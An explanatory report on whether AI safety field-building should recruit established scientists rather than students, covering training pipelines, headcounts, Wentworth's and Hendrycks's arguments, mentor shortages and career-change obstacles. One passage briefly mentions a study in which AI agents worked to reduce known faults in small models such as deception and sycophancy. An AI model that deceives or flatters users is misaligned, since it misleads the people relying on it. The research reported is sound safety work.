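# Recruiting Established Mid-Career Scientists into AI Safety Instead of Students

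## What is proposed, and how people enter AI safety now

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It includes technical research, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and policy work. Alignment, one part of AI safety, is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Field-building means recruiting, training and connecting people so that a field produces more and better work. In AI safety, it consists of student groups, courses, fellowships, career advice and grants.

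Much of this field-building targets people at the start of their careers. Some people in the field want to recruit physicists, mathematicians and machine-learning researchers who already have a body of work, and to rely less on teaching undergraduates. Two advocates of recruiting such people are John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, and Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who runs the Center for AI Safety. The two want to recruit different people for different work, and only Wentworth argues against the student route.

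At least one AI company has begun to act on part of this idea. In autumn 2026 Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, opened a residency for professors in quantitative disciplines, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into full-time AI safety work. Placements last from six weeks to six months, applicants need no background in machine learning, and pay is at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000. The company adapted the residency from an existing fellows programme, which it says showed how quickly new researchers can contribute. It does not present the residency as a substitute for hiring junior researchers.

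### The four premises

The full proposal, more scientists and fewer students, needs four things to be true:

1. What AI safety lacks is something that takes years to acquire, so a short course cannot supply it.
2. Someone who acquired it in another field can still use it in AI safety.
3. Enough of the people who have it will come.
4. For the same money, they return more than students do.

It is debatable what AI safety is short of. One candidate is research taste, the ability to judge which research questions are worth pursuing and how to scope them. Anthropic argues that as models improve, AI research depends more on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in quantitative fields are often already good at both. Another candidate is the capacity to supervise. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in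 the field and found a strong supply of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. Zurek was four months into the field at the time and drew heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, so the review is more useful as a guide to what insiders believe than as a measurement of the shortage.

The candidates may not carry over equally well, so it matters which is right. Taste in problems might carry over from physics, but knowing which alignment projects other people have already tried, and why those projects stalled, comes from time spent in AI safety, so a physicist arrives without it. Anthropic's evidence for carry-over is that many senior machine-learning researchers, including many of its own, started out as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. This shows that people can make the move, but it leaves out everyone who tried and failed,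 and it does not separate those who switched just after a doctorate from those who switched after twenty years.

Whether such people will come depends partly on pay, because a tenured professor who leaves gives up security, a research group and a standing in the discipline that took decades to build. Anthropic's pay scale suggests that the company does not expect interest in the subject alone to be enough.

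Suppose a programme spends *c* dollars on each person it takes in, a share *p* of them go on to work in AI safety, and each of those produces research worth *v*. The programme then returns *pv/c* per dollar, and the proposal requires this return to be higher for the next scientist than for the next student. MATS (2026), a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, offered its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month. Anthropic's residents receive roughly $29,000 to $42,000 a month, six to eight times as much. Compute and mentors' time add to the costs of both programmes and narrow the ratio, but *pv* still has to be several times higher for a resident than for a fellow.

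Students may also become useful sooner than sceptics assume. Kairos (2026), an organisation that supports university groups and runs research training, used to estimate that its most promising participants needed one to three years before they did useful work, but now estimates five to nine months. That figure covers only the participants Kairos judges strongest, around the top tenth in one programme and the top third in another, and Kairos has an interest in a low estimate. Still, it bears directly on a common argument for recruiting experienced people, that there is no time to wait for students to mature.

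The premises can fail separately. If the scarce skill can be taught in months, there is little reason to prefer scientists to students. If only the claim about money is wrong, a funder could still sensibly recruit some scientists, but not with money that would otherwise go to students.

### Who counts as mid-career

In this report, a mid-career scientist is someone with their own research record in another field or in mainstream machine learning, regardless of age or credentials. They range from experienced postdocs to professors and senior industry researchers.

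Physics postdocs are early in their careers but can have the skills of senior scientists. They qualify if they have chosen problems and carried them through to publication, rather than only executing a supervisor's plan. For postdocs, the proposal differs little from the existing route, because some fellowships already accept applicants at any career stage. Postdocs also have no tenure to lose, so even if they move readily, that is weak evidence that professors would.

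A self-taught researcher without a doctorate qualifies through work in machine learning or another field. Someone whose whole record is in AI safety does not need recruiting, because they are already in the field. At least one programme for independent researchers applies much the same test. MATS runs a separate residency that lasts six to 24 months and pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, and according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory on a personal website, it judges applicants by the quality of their work rather than their titles.

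A professor who spends one day a week on AI safety is clearly a mid-career scientist, but it is hard to decide how much of a contribution to count. The time amounts to a fifth of a full-time post. The professor may also change the topics of a few doctoral students, which would move several full-time researchers into safety, or may only add a paragraph on safety to papers the group would have written anyway.

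The definition excludes experienced managers who have never done research, yet Zurek lists research managers among the hardest people to find and adds that a great one need not be a great researcher. If managers are the real shortage, recruiting theoretical physicists is an indirect way to fix it. A related study, *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), tests whether IT consulting firms could supply engineers and researchers for AI safety, using LinkedIn résumés to estimate the pool and a work trial of several days to check ability. Many of these consultants have experience but no research record, so a good result would support hiring experienced engineers without changing the case for recruiting scientists.

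The professor and the manager also show that "bringing in senior people" can mean three different things. In a full career change, a researcher leaves one field for a job in AI safety, which is what Anthropic wants its residents to be able to do. In a partial shift of topic, the researcher keeps the same post and moves some projects into AI safety. This is a smaller commitment and easier to reverse, so it may not last. Hiring for non-research work means finding a head of operations, a lawyer or someone who knows how a legislature functions. Zurek reports that organisations can usually fill finance and legal posts from outside the field, while programme management tends to need people who already understand it. For senior operations posts, employers mostly find junior candidates who share the mission and senior candidates who do not. Hiring an excellent finance director from industry does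 not show whether a topologist can do alignment research.

### The route in today

People usually enter AI safety through the student pipeline, which starts at a university. Students meet the subject through a campus group. Kairos gives many of these groups money and mentors, and has grown from supporting 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Others begin with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact is the largest provider named in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, and its courses have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021.

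Technical skills come next. ARENA, a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London, asks participants to know Python and basic linear algebra, calculus and probability, and covers all their costs. After that, a newcomer looks for a first research project under a mentor, often through SPAR, the large training programme that Kairos runs, and then for a full-time fellowship. The best known fellowship is MATS. Its autumn 2026 cohort lasted ten weeks, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several non-profits. MATS now runs three cohorts a year. cleverhack lists an optional extension of six to twelve months, after which fellows frequently take jobs at AI companies. Few people go through every stage, and some skip most of them.

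Places are hard to get. Zurek found acceptance rates below 3 per cent at many fellowships. cleverhack repeats a higher estimate of 3 to 10 per cent for selective full-time programmes and closer to 20 per cent for part-time remote ones. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months before, and expected to accept well over 500 people, or about one in twelve. Kairos says many of the additional applications were weak, though the number of strong ones also rose.

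Most of this pipeline is aimed at students, but some experienced professionals also enter through it. *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) describes GovAI's three-month research fellowships as open to early-career people and to established professionals new to AI governance. The think tank IAPS has a senior fellow grade, and its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes a former senior US Army official with more than two decades in national security and technology policy. However, experienced people have nothing on the scale of the campus groups. Several organisations, including Successif, advise them, but Zurek found none that reaches large numbers of experienced people, gives them a way to build credibility in the field, and then connects them with employers. Kairos has said it will add workshops for mid-career people.

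### How big the field is, and how many it trains

According to 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. The later figure comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 respectively in 2022.

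These numbers are rough. McAleese listed organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess for each. The method misses people who work on safety part-time, such as a professor who spends one day a week on it. One reader pointed out that McAleese had revised his historical figures upwards each time and suggested that the 2025 total might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. The early figures are too high, because the model gives each organisation its present staff from the year it was founded. McAleese accepted that his figure of about 50 for 2015 was too high after another reader, who was there at the time, remembered 30 at most. So "a few dozen" in 2017 is believable, and "over a thousand" in 2025 is probably an undercount.

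BlueDot's courses provide similar evidence. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of their participants now hold full-time AI safety roles. Unless BlueDot trained almost the entire field, either the field is much larger than McAleese's figure of 1,100 or BlueDot counts roles that McAleese would not.

Zurek looked for a reliable headcount for 2026 and found none. Published papers provide another measure. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by topic, and found that safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 per cent of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 per cent) in 2025. They wrote the paper to argue that safety research ignores racial harm, and their definition of safety includes interpretability and security as well as alignment. A paper count cannot be converted directly into a headcount, but it covers academics whom a survey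 of safety organisations would miss. It also suggests that many researchers have changed topic without changing employer.

The number of training places is large by comparison. According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation, another field-building organisation, expected about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. Zurek gives a range of 2,000 to 2,500 for research. The often-repeated figure of 2,500 is the top of that range, which is partly extrapolated from data that stop in late 2024. SPAR's growth since the spring makes the upper end more plausible.

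One year's research fellowships offer about twice as many places as there were full-time workers in the whole field in 2025, by McAleese's count. This comparison overstates how many people are entering, since one person can take several fellowships and some fellowships are part-time. It is also not known how many fellows stay. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* assembled records on more than 600 former fellows but leaves open what share are still in the field after one, two or three years. Even if the true workforce were double McAleese's figure, there would be about one new research fellow a year for every person already in the field, including administrators and campaigners, and only some of those people are in a position to mentor anyone.

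## The arguments of John Wentworth and Dan Hendrycks

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, Wentworth argues that the student pipeline brings in the wrong people. He starts by claiming that most people in AI safety are "streetlighting", or working on problems because they are easy and not because they matter most. The term comes from the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth does not defend this claim in the post but refers doubters to earlier writing, then discusses how he thinks the field got into this state and whom it should recruit instead. Readers who reject the claim have little reason to accept his recruiting advice.

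### Why researchers end up on easy problems

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees at a mid-tier university. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. In Wentworth's view, Bob has not advanced any problem that matters, but funders find it much easier to see that he has results than to judge whether they are important.

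Modest differences in survival compound over successive funding rounds. Suppose half of all newcomers start on hard problems and half on easy ones, and in each round 40 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second continue. After three rounds, only one in nine of the remaining researchers works on a hard problem, even if nobody ever judged the easy problems more important.

Wentworth adds a psychological cause. Carol, his third character, also studies latent knowledge. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all. She sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she goes back to something easier. Only afterwards does she justify the switch, for example by saying that near-term AI systems will handle the hard part. If someone talks her out of that justification,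 she finds another. Wentworth concludes that the field needs people who can see a way to start on the hard problems and so don't turn away from them.

Leo Gao commented on the post, agreeing that a lot of current work is streetlighting but not that the whole field has gone wrong. He said that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work anyway. He pointed to language models, which critics dismissed for years as shallow pattern matching, and to early papers on scaling them up, which few researchers noticed at the time. Wentworth answered that he worried less about poor work than about the worst work spreading best. He made an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, which he thought might be on track if the field had about ten times as long as he expected it to have. This is a large exception because interpretability is experimental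 work that many newcomers do.

LessWrong users rate each year's posts again in a later review, and reviewers disagreed about this one. One gave it −4 and wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation of problems people can solve. Another gave it +4 and praised the account of streetlighting and recruitment, but thought people with well-developed curiosity and research taste can do great work without aiming directly at the hard problems.

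### Who enters, and what they lack

Wentworth blames the recruiting, because he believes most newcomers have come through student clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. He describes the clubs' members as ordinary science and engineering undergraduates from ordinary universities who lack the skill to see how to approach the hard problems.

A commenter with MATS's admissions figures called this "quite wrong". Only about 20 per cent of participants in the previous four or so cohorts were undergraduates. About half were students at any level, and the rest were working professionals. Applicants came mostly through personal recommendations, followed by posts on X, an introductory course, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and, in sixth place, AI safety student groups. These referral figures don't show where people first heard about AI safety. An engineer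 who joined a campus club at 19 and applied to MATS at 26 on a friend's advice would be counted under personal recommendations.

Wentworth was wrong about where MATS finds its participants, but few of them had the training he was asking for. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 10 per cent of that cohort's 63 participants, or about six people, had a PhD. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* puts the usual share of postdocs at about 10 per cent. MATS wanted more, but it was relying on the wider AI safety community to reach them and doubted that the community was doing so.

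He describes that training as roughly "physics postdoc" and says that a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, gives less general technical skill. He had tried to teach people himself and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. One hostile reviewer reduced the proposal to "recruit smarter people to the field", a reading Wentworth had already rejected in reply to a commenter called aysja. She doubted that the hard problems require a physicist's kind of intelligence and thought they needed creativity and a willingness to stay confused for years. Wentworth agreed that intelligence was necessary, but said he had picked physics postdocs mostly because they know a lot of applied mathematics. He wrote that people usually start to make progress on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already know and borrowing the tools.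 For example, a physicist who knows how temperature summarises the motion of countless molecules might look for similar summaries of a neural network's billions of parameters.

In the same discussion he wrote that self-study can in principle supply most of this knowledge, and that when people fail to teach themselves, the main reason is lack of motivation. He has only an undergraduate degree. This is consistent with the post, because the years of study are necessary with or without a university. But it weakens the case for recruiting by career stage. A physics postdoc is a convenient sign that someone has the knowledge, but a well-read programmer without a doctorate may have it too. The argument also gives no reason to prefer a professor of 50 to a postdoc of 30, unless the professor knows more of the relevant mathematics.

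The pipeline's admissions rules give this knowledge little weight. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that applicants for experimental work in the summer 2026 cohort received a composite score based 50 per cent on research skills, 35 per cent on technical execution and 15 per cent on soft skills. Mathematics made up a fifth of technical execution, or 7 per cent of the total. MATS also multiplied the research-skills score by 0.6 when an applicant's experience was distant from the projects on offer. A physicist in that position with equal marks on all three parts would lose a fifth of the total. Theory was a separate track, so these weights don't show how MATS judged applicants there.

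### Would physicists make progress?

Wentworth argues from personal experience that physicists who grasp the hard parts of alignment tend to see at once how they could start on them, and he cites the people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. Some physicists do come to this kind of work. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a visit to that unusually theoretical organisation at the invitation of a physics postdoc from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. But people who attend a theory conference have already chosen the subject, and seeing how to start on a problem does not mean they will make progress on it. One commenter asked whether anyone had tested what physics postdocs do with these problems, and Wentworth's post describes no such test.

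A field-builder who had recruited in France thought that people had more or less run the test already and that it had failed. He had organised a symposium on corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that accept correction, and had invited mathematical olympiad medallists and students from the École normale supérieure in Paris. Those who later did well in the field were the motivated people who had read widely about AI risk, not the most brilliant. He also cited Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who he thought had applied familiar techniques to a convenient problem while working on safety at OpenAI. Most of the French recruits were too young to know as much mathematics as Wentworth had in mind, as the field-builder partly conceded. Aaronson is a better test, but he is one person and not a physicist.

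Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has as low an opinion of the field as Wentworth but expects little from recruiting established scientists. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that nobody can pay "legible geniuses from other fields" $5 million each and expect great alignment work. In his view, such people proved themselves in fields where they could quickly tell good results from bad, and they may do worse without that feedback. They would not know where the real difficulties lie, and neither they nor their funders could judge the work. The point about feedback applies more to an experimental physicist than to a string theorist, who may go a whole career without a decisive experiment. Yudkowsky also wrote that in a world likely to survive, half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead. He conceded that very talented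 people have better odds than a random person, especially if they are still in their twenties, interested and well read, which favours physicists near the start of their careers.

Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones. Another commenter noted that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, had answered Yudkowsky's list of difficulties with 27 points of disagreement. A physicist could therefore make steady progress for years on a problem that turns out not to matter. The commenter guessed that persisting with such problems had set alignment back about as much as streetlighting had.

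### A community apart

Wentworth wanted the physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, because he thought the field rewards easy work and would draw them towards doing it. Two people on the theoretical side were uneasy about such isolation. One of ILIAD's organisers called Wentworth's dismissal of mainstream research unfair and expected theory to become useful through contact with ordinary experiments. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, thought MIRI had already suffered from being an echo chamber that gave too little attention to earlier research.

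The disagreement came up again when a physics doctoral student asked in the comments how to start. One reply advised the student to think the problem through from scratch and to study the existing field as an anthropologist would study aliens. Others recommended MATS for its mentors and for the chance to hear the arguments for different research directions, while a critic warned that MATS would push the student into streetlighting. Newcomers who avoid the existing community would lose contact with the people who could tell them which projects have already stalled.

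### Hendrycks and the machine-learning community

Hendrycks wants to recruit far more people than Wentworth does, and to draw them from machine learning. In 2021 he and his co-authors wrote a paper listing open safety problems for machine-learning researchers, and he explained its purpose in the Alignment Newsletter. The problems included making models reliable in unfamiliar situations, detecting misuse and keeping models honest. He thought that solving them all would take thousands of researchers, and that more than a third of the machine-learning research community should work on safety. He expected safety to come from many small improvements, which a few specialists could not produce. He also expected a larger community to make safety methods cheaper and developers more willing to adopt them. By Silva and Oduro's count, safety's share of AI conference papers in 2025 was about a fifth of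 the share of researchers Hendrycks wanted working on it.

In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author made a different argument. They argued that experiments on the most advanced systems were becoming so expensive that a handful of researchers would decide what to try on them, and that most leading researchers had little sympathy for safety. They wanted to win over more of these researchers, including in China, though they did not expect money alone to do it. They also wanted to train safety-minded people to become leading researchers. Neither argument gives a reason to stop teaching students, and Hendrycks himself took up safety research as an undergraduate. Recruiting thousands of researchers, as the other argument proposes, would require newcomers at every level. The argument about who steers the most advanced systems is the stronger reason to pursue senior people.

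Wentworth and Hendrycks disagree about what good research looks like. Hendrycks trusts the machine learning practice of breaking a large goal into small problems with measurable scores, because it has the best record of solving technical problems in AI. He thought the older, mathematical style of safety research had made little progress and could not absorb many people. Wentworth thinks Bob went wrong because he was drawn to measurable progress. Hendrycks also wanted to integrate the alignment community with outside researchers, whereas Wentworth wants to keep them separate. Hendrycks told the community to welcome "serious hypercompetent researchers who do not post on internet forums". He proposed to attract them with interesting problems and prestige, without mentioning human-level AI, because most academics would not engage with it.

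Hendrycks and his co-author had a worry similar to Wentworth's, that research with only an indirect link to catastrophe can drift from its purpose when the people doing it do not share that purpose. They wanted researchers and grantmakers who care about catastrophic risk to keep the work relevant. This works only if grantmakers can tell which work is relevant, and Wentworth thinks they mostly cannot. Hendrycks and his co-author also meant their approach to be used alongside existing ones, so a funder who is unsure who is right could pay for some of each.

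### The shortage of supervisors

Employers want experienced people because they cannot supervise the juniors they already have. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. They said each senior researcher can guide only a few people, so even organisations with money to spare hire only those who need little guidance. They also valued research taste highly and found it hard to develop in others. A few large organisations could supervise more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

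MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work, and reported impressions rather than counts. It also trains the juniors these employers hire, so it has a stake in how the employers describe their needs. Its account of the supervisor shortage agrees with Zurek's review, but neither measures how large the shortage is.

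A professor from another field could do part of a mentor's job immediately, because turning a vague question into a feasible project, spotting a weak argument and telling a student when to stop are much the same in physics and in alignment. But they would still have to learn to judge which alignment projects deserve a year of someone's time, and until then they would take up an existing mentor's hours instead of adding to the supply. Employers also wouldn't yet trust their references for junior researchers. Employers told MATS that they rely on references from AI safety researchers whose judgement they know, and largely ignore ordinary academic ones because every professor calls their students brilliant. A professor new to the field would need a reference from one of those researchers as much as any student does.

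Management may be easier to move into. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that field-building neglects the opportunity to recruit "amplifiers", people who manage others and know enough of the technical side to follow the work. Kidd went almost straight from a physics doctorate to running MATS, and he says the doctorate helped with funders. But he had also run a university effective altruism group for three or four years and taken part in MATS's pilot programme, so his case does not show how much a physics background alone would have helped.

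### What AI does to the scarce skill

Wentworth wrote his post before AI systems could do much research mathematics. They now do a good deal of it, which weakens his premise. Someone who can state a problem precisely can ask a model which tools fit and have it work through the derivation, without spending years learning those tools. A person still has to state the problem and notice when a borrowed tool solves a different one. Carol was stuck because she did not yet have a precise question. Broad technical knowledge may still help her find one, but it is now less valuable for doing the calculation.

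Where researchers can measure success, AI is also taking over the choice of method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed a training method, tested it, read the scores and tried again for up to 48 hours. The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. These ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

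Something similar holds for designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight machine-learning problems. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, so participants differed only in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time of the best expert on each task to reach the same score, though the margin of error ranged from barely more efficient to more than four times as efficient. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, clear feedback and gave them to every participant already defined.

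AI does worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Baig, Joren and Benton estimated that another researcher would agree 77 per cent of the time. That estimate overstates how often experts agree, because the test keeps only confident judgements with a clear gap between the two proposals. Before the researchers had discussed their views, agreement was only 53 per cent. *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred proposal would have worked. Outside safety, *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-generated research proposals that matched nothing humans went on to publish with human papers that the AI had not anticipated. Experts who did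 not know which was which judged the AI-generated proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed.

Research taste has probably become more valuable relative to mathematics, at least where nobody can score the results. The employers MATS interviewed similarly expected demand to fall for junior technical work within two to five years and rise for people who can judge what is worth doing. They had already found that senior engineers catch bad AI-written code that juniors accept.

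Taste does not necessarily come with seniority. MATS gave 393 applicants an exercise in assessing a hypothetical research direction. Mentors ranked 47 per cent of those with the top grade as candidates they might take, compared with 12 per cent of those with the bottom grade. Yet scores on the exercise had almost no correlation (0.03) with the composite score, half of which was for research skills. The applicants had already passed a cut based on the composite, which would make any real correlation look weaker, and a single exercise is a limited measure of taste. It is also unknown whether taste carries over from another field, because the experts in *TASTE* were all AI safety researchers. A cheap first test would be to give the same 92 pairs to physicists who have never worked on AI.

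## Persuading and placing experienced people

Even if a physicist's skills carry over to AI safety, the physicist has to want to leave physics, and someone in AI safety has to hire them. Organisations in the field have tried to win over leading researchers with money but report little success.

### Offers of money

In March 2022 Yudkowsky answered readers' questions on LessWrong, in a session that MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) had announced. One reader asked about hiring Terence Tao, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician. Yudkowsky replied that MIRI would certainly pay Tao if he came to them wanting to work on the problem. But whenever Yudkowsky had suggested approaching people at that level, advisers told him that money does not get them to work on problems that don't interest them. He wrote that "we have already extensively verified" this for university professors. He did not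 say how many professors had refused or what anyone had offered them.

Someone in a related discussion added that people had offered a small number of leading researchers more than $500,000 a year. By this account, most academics in machine learning and computer science were used to such offers and often turned them down, and a few reacted badly. The same person thought some mathematicians might respond differently. If these were the refusals Yudkowsky had in mind, they are weak evidence of how theoretical physicists would respond.

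Nobody in these discussions seemed to know whether Tao had ever received an offer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on a podcast that he had talked to Tao about AI safety and called it more pressing than proving the Riemann hypothesis. But he was describing an effort that the world's best scientists would begin once AI became dangerous enough, not a job.

In 2022, Hendrycks and his co-author doubted that money would be enough to attract top researchers. They pointed out that Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton still held university posts alongside their jobs at Meta and Google, and that Yoshua Bengio worked only in academia, although companies would have paid for more of their time. They thought a problem had to be both interesting and clear enough to start on to attract such people. They also expected top researchers to dismiss warnings from anyone who had contributed little to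 machine learning.

The physicists Wentworth wants to recruit would need a different reason to come, because nobody has managed to define the problems he cares about. Offering professors tractable problems risks more streetlighting, where researchers work on what is easy instead of what matters, but offering them the hard problem would probably put most of them off. One LessWrong commenter thought the lack of well-defined work limited what money could do, since there was little to pay for and employers could not tell whether a hired expert was helping.

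In the 2022 essay on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky expressed slightly more hope for paying large rewards afterwards to anyone who produced good work. Funders would not have to guess which geniuses would succeed, but someone would still have to recognise the good work, and he doubted that funders could.

Job security may persuade people whom salary does not. A commenter familiar with French mathematics said that mathematicians who cared most about money would already work in finance, but that many badly want a permanent post before they are 35. He suggested promising that 80 per cent of trainees would get a research post of three to five years after their doctorates, and that 80 per cent of those would then get a permanent one, so just under two-thirds of trainees would end up with tenure. Few AI safety organisations could make that promise, because most depend on donations that a funder can withdraw.

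Poor recruiting may explain some of the failures. In 2022, people usually got into MIRI by applying for a workshop or building a reputation on the Alignment Forum, a members' site for alignment research. One commenter, who knew a fair number of academics in the hard sciences, could not think of any who would go to that trouble for a job they expected to go to someone better qualified. Another had published work on the forum about a problem MIRI said it cared about, waited months for a reply and got one dismissive sentence. He then found an ordinary software job in under a month. A former MIRI recruiter said the organisation had made only a half-hearted effort to hire, mainly because it lacked managers for new staff.

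### Why academics kept their distance

David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compares their wariness to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Alignment research appeared on LessWrong beside posts on transhumanism, which added to the wariness. Krueger reported that some established researchers concluded the site's users were very confident and knew very little.

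Safety researchers also made little effort to be read elsewhere. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that people outside universities had given him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write that kind of paper, or they were too busy. A professor who followed only the conferences would have missed much of their work.

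Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Both are signs of interest among students and junior researchers, but students can also draw their professors into the field. Saphra and a co-author argued in 2024 that some language researchers had taken up the mechanistic branch of interpretability partly because students wanted supervisors and funders wanted people to give grants to. If that is common, cutting back on students would also remove one of the cheaper ways to reach professors.

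The remaining obstacles are more practical. Universities cannot afford to train the largest models, and Transformer reports that many academics think they must join a company to do relevant work, although some company employees have hardly more access than academics do. Those who join may lose the freedom to publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, and said colleagues avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. An academic who turned down industry to stay independent is unlikely to accept such restrictions for a higher salary.

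### Successif

Successif works with people who are already considering a career change. Its founders started it in May 2022 as EA Pathfinder because they believed that many experienced professionals shared the aims of effective altruism but did not know how to help, and that existing career advice was mostly for young people. Successif asked for at least five years of professional experience and some understanding of catastrophic risks. Its first 102 clients were interested in several causes, with 38 naming AI safety and 44 naming global health.

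An adviser starts with what the client already does unusually well and looks for work that uses it. Someone who wants to audit AI systems for catastrophic risks, for example, might first take an ordinary auditing job. The adviser and client then compare options in one-to-one calls. Clients can also join a peer group and attend workshops on changing careers. Some of the workshops are for women, who in Successif's experience often apply for jobs below their level.

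In October 2023 Successif started an AI programme and reserved most of its individual advising for that programme's participants. Staff research the job market by reading organisations' strategy documents and interviewing people in the field. They keep a database of the roles they think matter most, listing each role's tasks, required skills, likely employers and common interview questions. They published only part of it because they did not want to help applicants with no interest in reducing risk win the same jobs. Clients get skills assessments, interview practice and introductions to employers. The training modules covered media work, policy advocacy, policy analysis and governance research. None taught technical research, although Successif offered some of them to technical researchers who wanted to publicise their findings.

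By 2025 Successif's advisers had held more than 400 sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals. *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* describes what held these people back. Many did not know where to start, or sent off a few applications and lost heart. People used to being the expert felt they had nothing to offer. Some felt guilty about disrupting their families or leaving their teams, and others worried about money or having to relocate. Many kept taking courses because studying was more comfortable than applying.

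Successif therefore tells clients to study less, produce something employers can see, and meet people. One client talked to about 100 people before a referral led to a job. Another volunteered for four organisations, none of which had advertised for help, and eventually joined an advisory board.

Successif gives examples of job offers its clients received, but no total for how many found work in AI safety. A school principal and a consultant got offers as research managers, an engineer got one in communications, and a digital designer got one as a project director. Others, such as machine-learning engineers, kept the same kind of job and changed employer. These cases show that experienced people can move into AI safety, but none involves a scientist who switched research fields.

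Even a total would need careful reading. High Impact Professionals, which runs a similar service for several causes, to its credit disclosed in its report on 2025 that it had checked its figures and removed a small number of career changes that never happened. A funder would also want to know how many clients would have made the move without an adviser, which is much harder to establish.

### What entrants and employers report

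In 2026, two professionals trying to enter AI safety published two rounds of interviews about why organisations complained of a shortage of experienced staff while experienced applicants could not get hired. Both rounds mainly concerned operations, management and policy, so they are indirect evidence about scientists.

In the first round, they approached about 20 organisations and obtained seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written reply. Nearly everyone said or implied that they usually hired through personal contacts. Open advertisements brought in few suitable people, and AI-written applications had made it harder to tell who could think clearly. Employers also disagreed about what to look for, so one organisation could overlook an applicant who was an obvious choice for another. Some put commitment to the mission first and assumed the rest could be learned, while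 others put professional skill first and thought that anyone willing to accept the pay was probably committed enough.

The second round added 18 experienced professionals and seven people on the hiring side. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in fields such as law, government, technology and healthcare. Thirteen people called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven could no longer keep trying, and five had started their own projects after months of looking for a way in. Only three had won a transition grant or a paid fellowship.

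This sample probably makes the route look worse than it is. Most of the 18 got in touch because of the first article, which had described the route as broken, and the interviewers did not separate people who had found a job from those still looking. Employers also had some reason to be cautious. One organisation found that applicants with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did well.

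Still, the reliance on contacts is plausible because employers outside these studies also describe it. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that hiring someone he knows is much easier because he has to vet a stranger from scratch. A mid-career scientist is almost always a stranger, and a small AI safety team will find it hard to judge twenty years of publications in another discipline.

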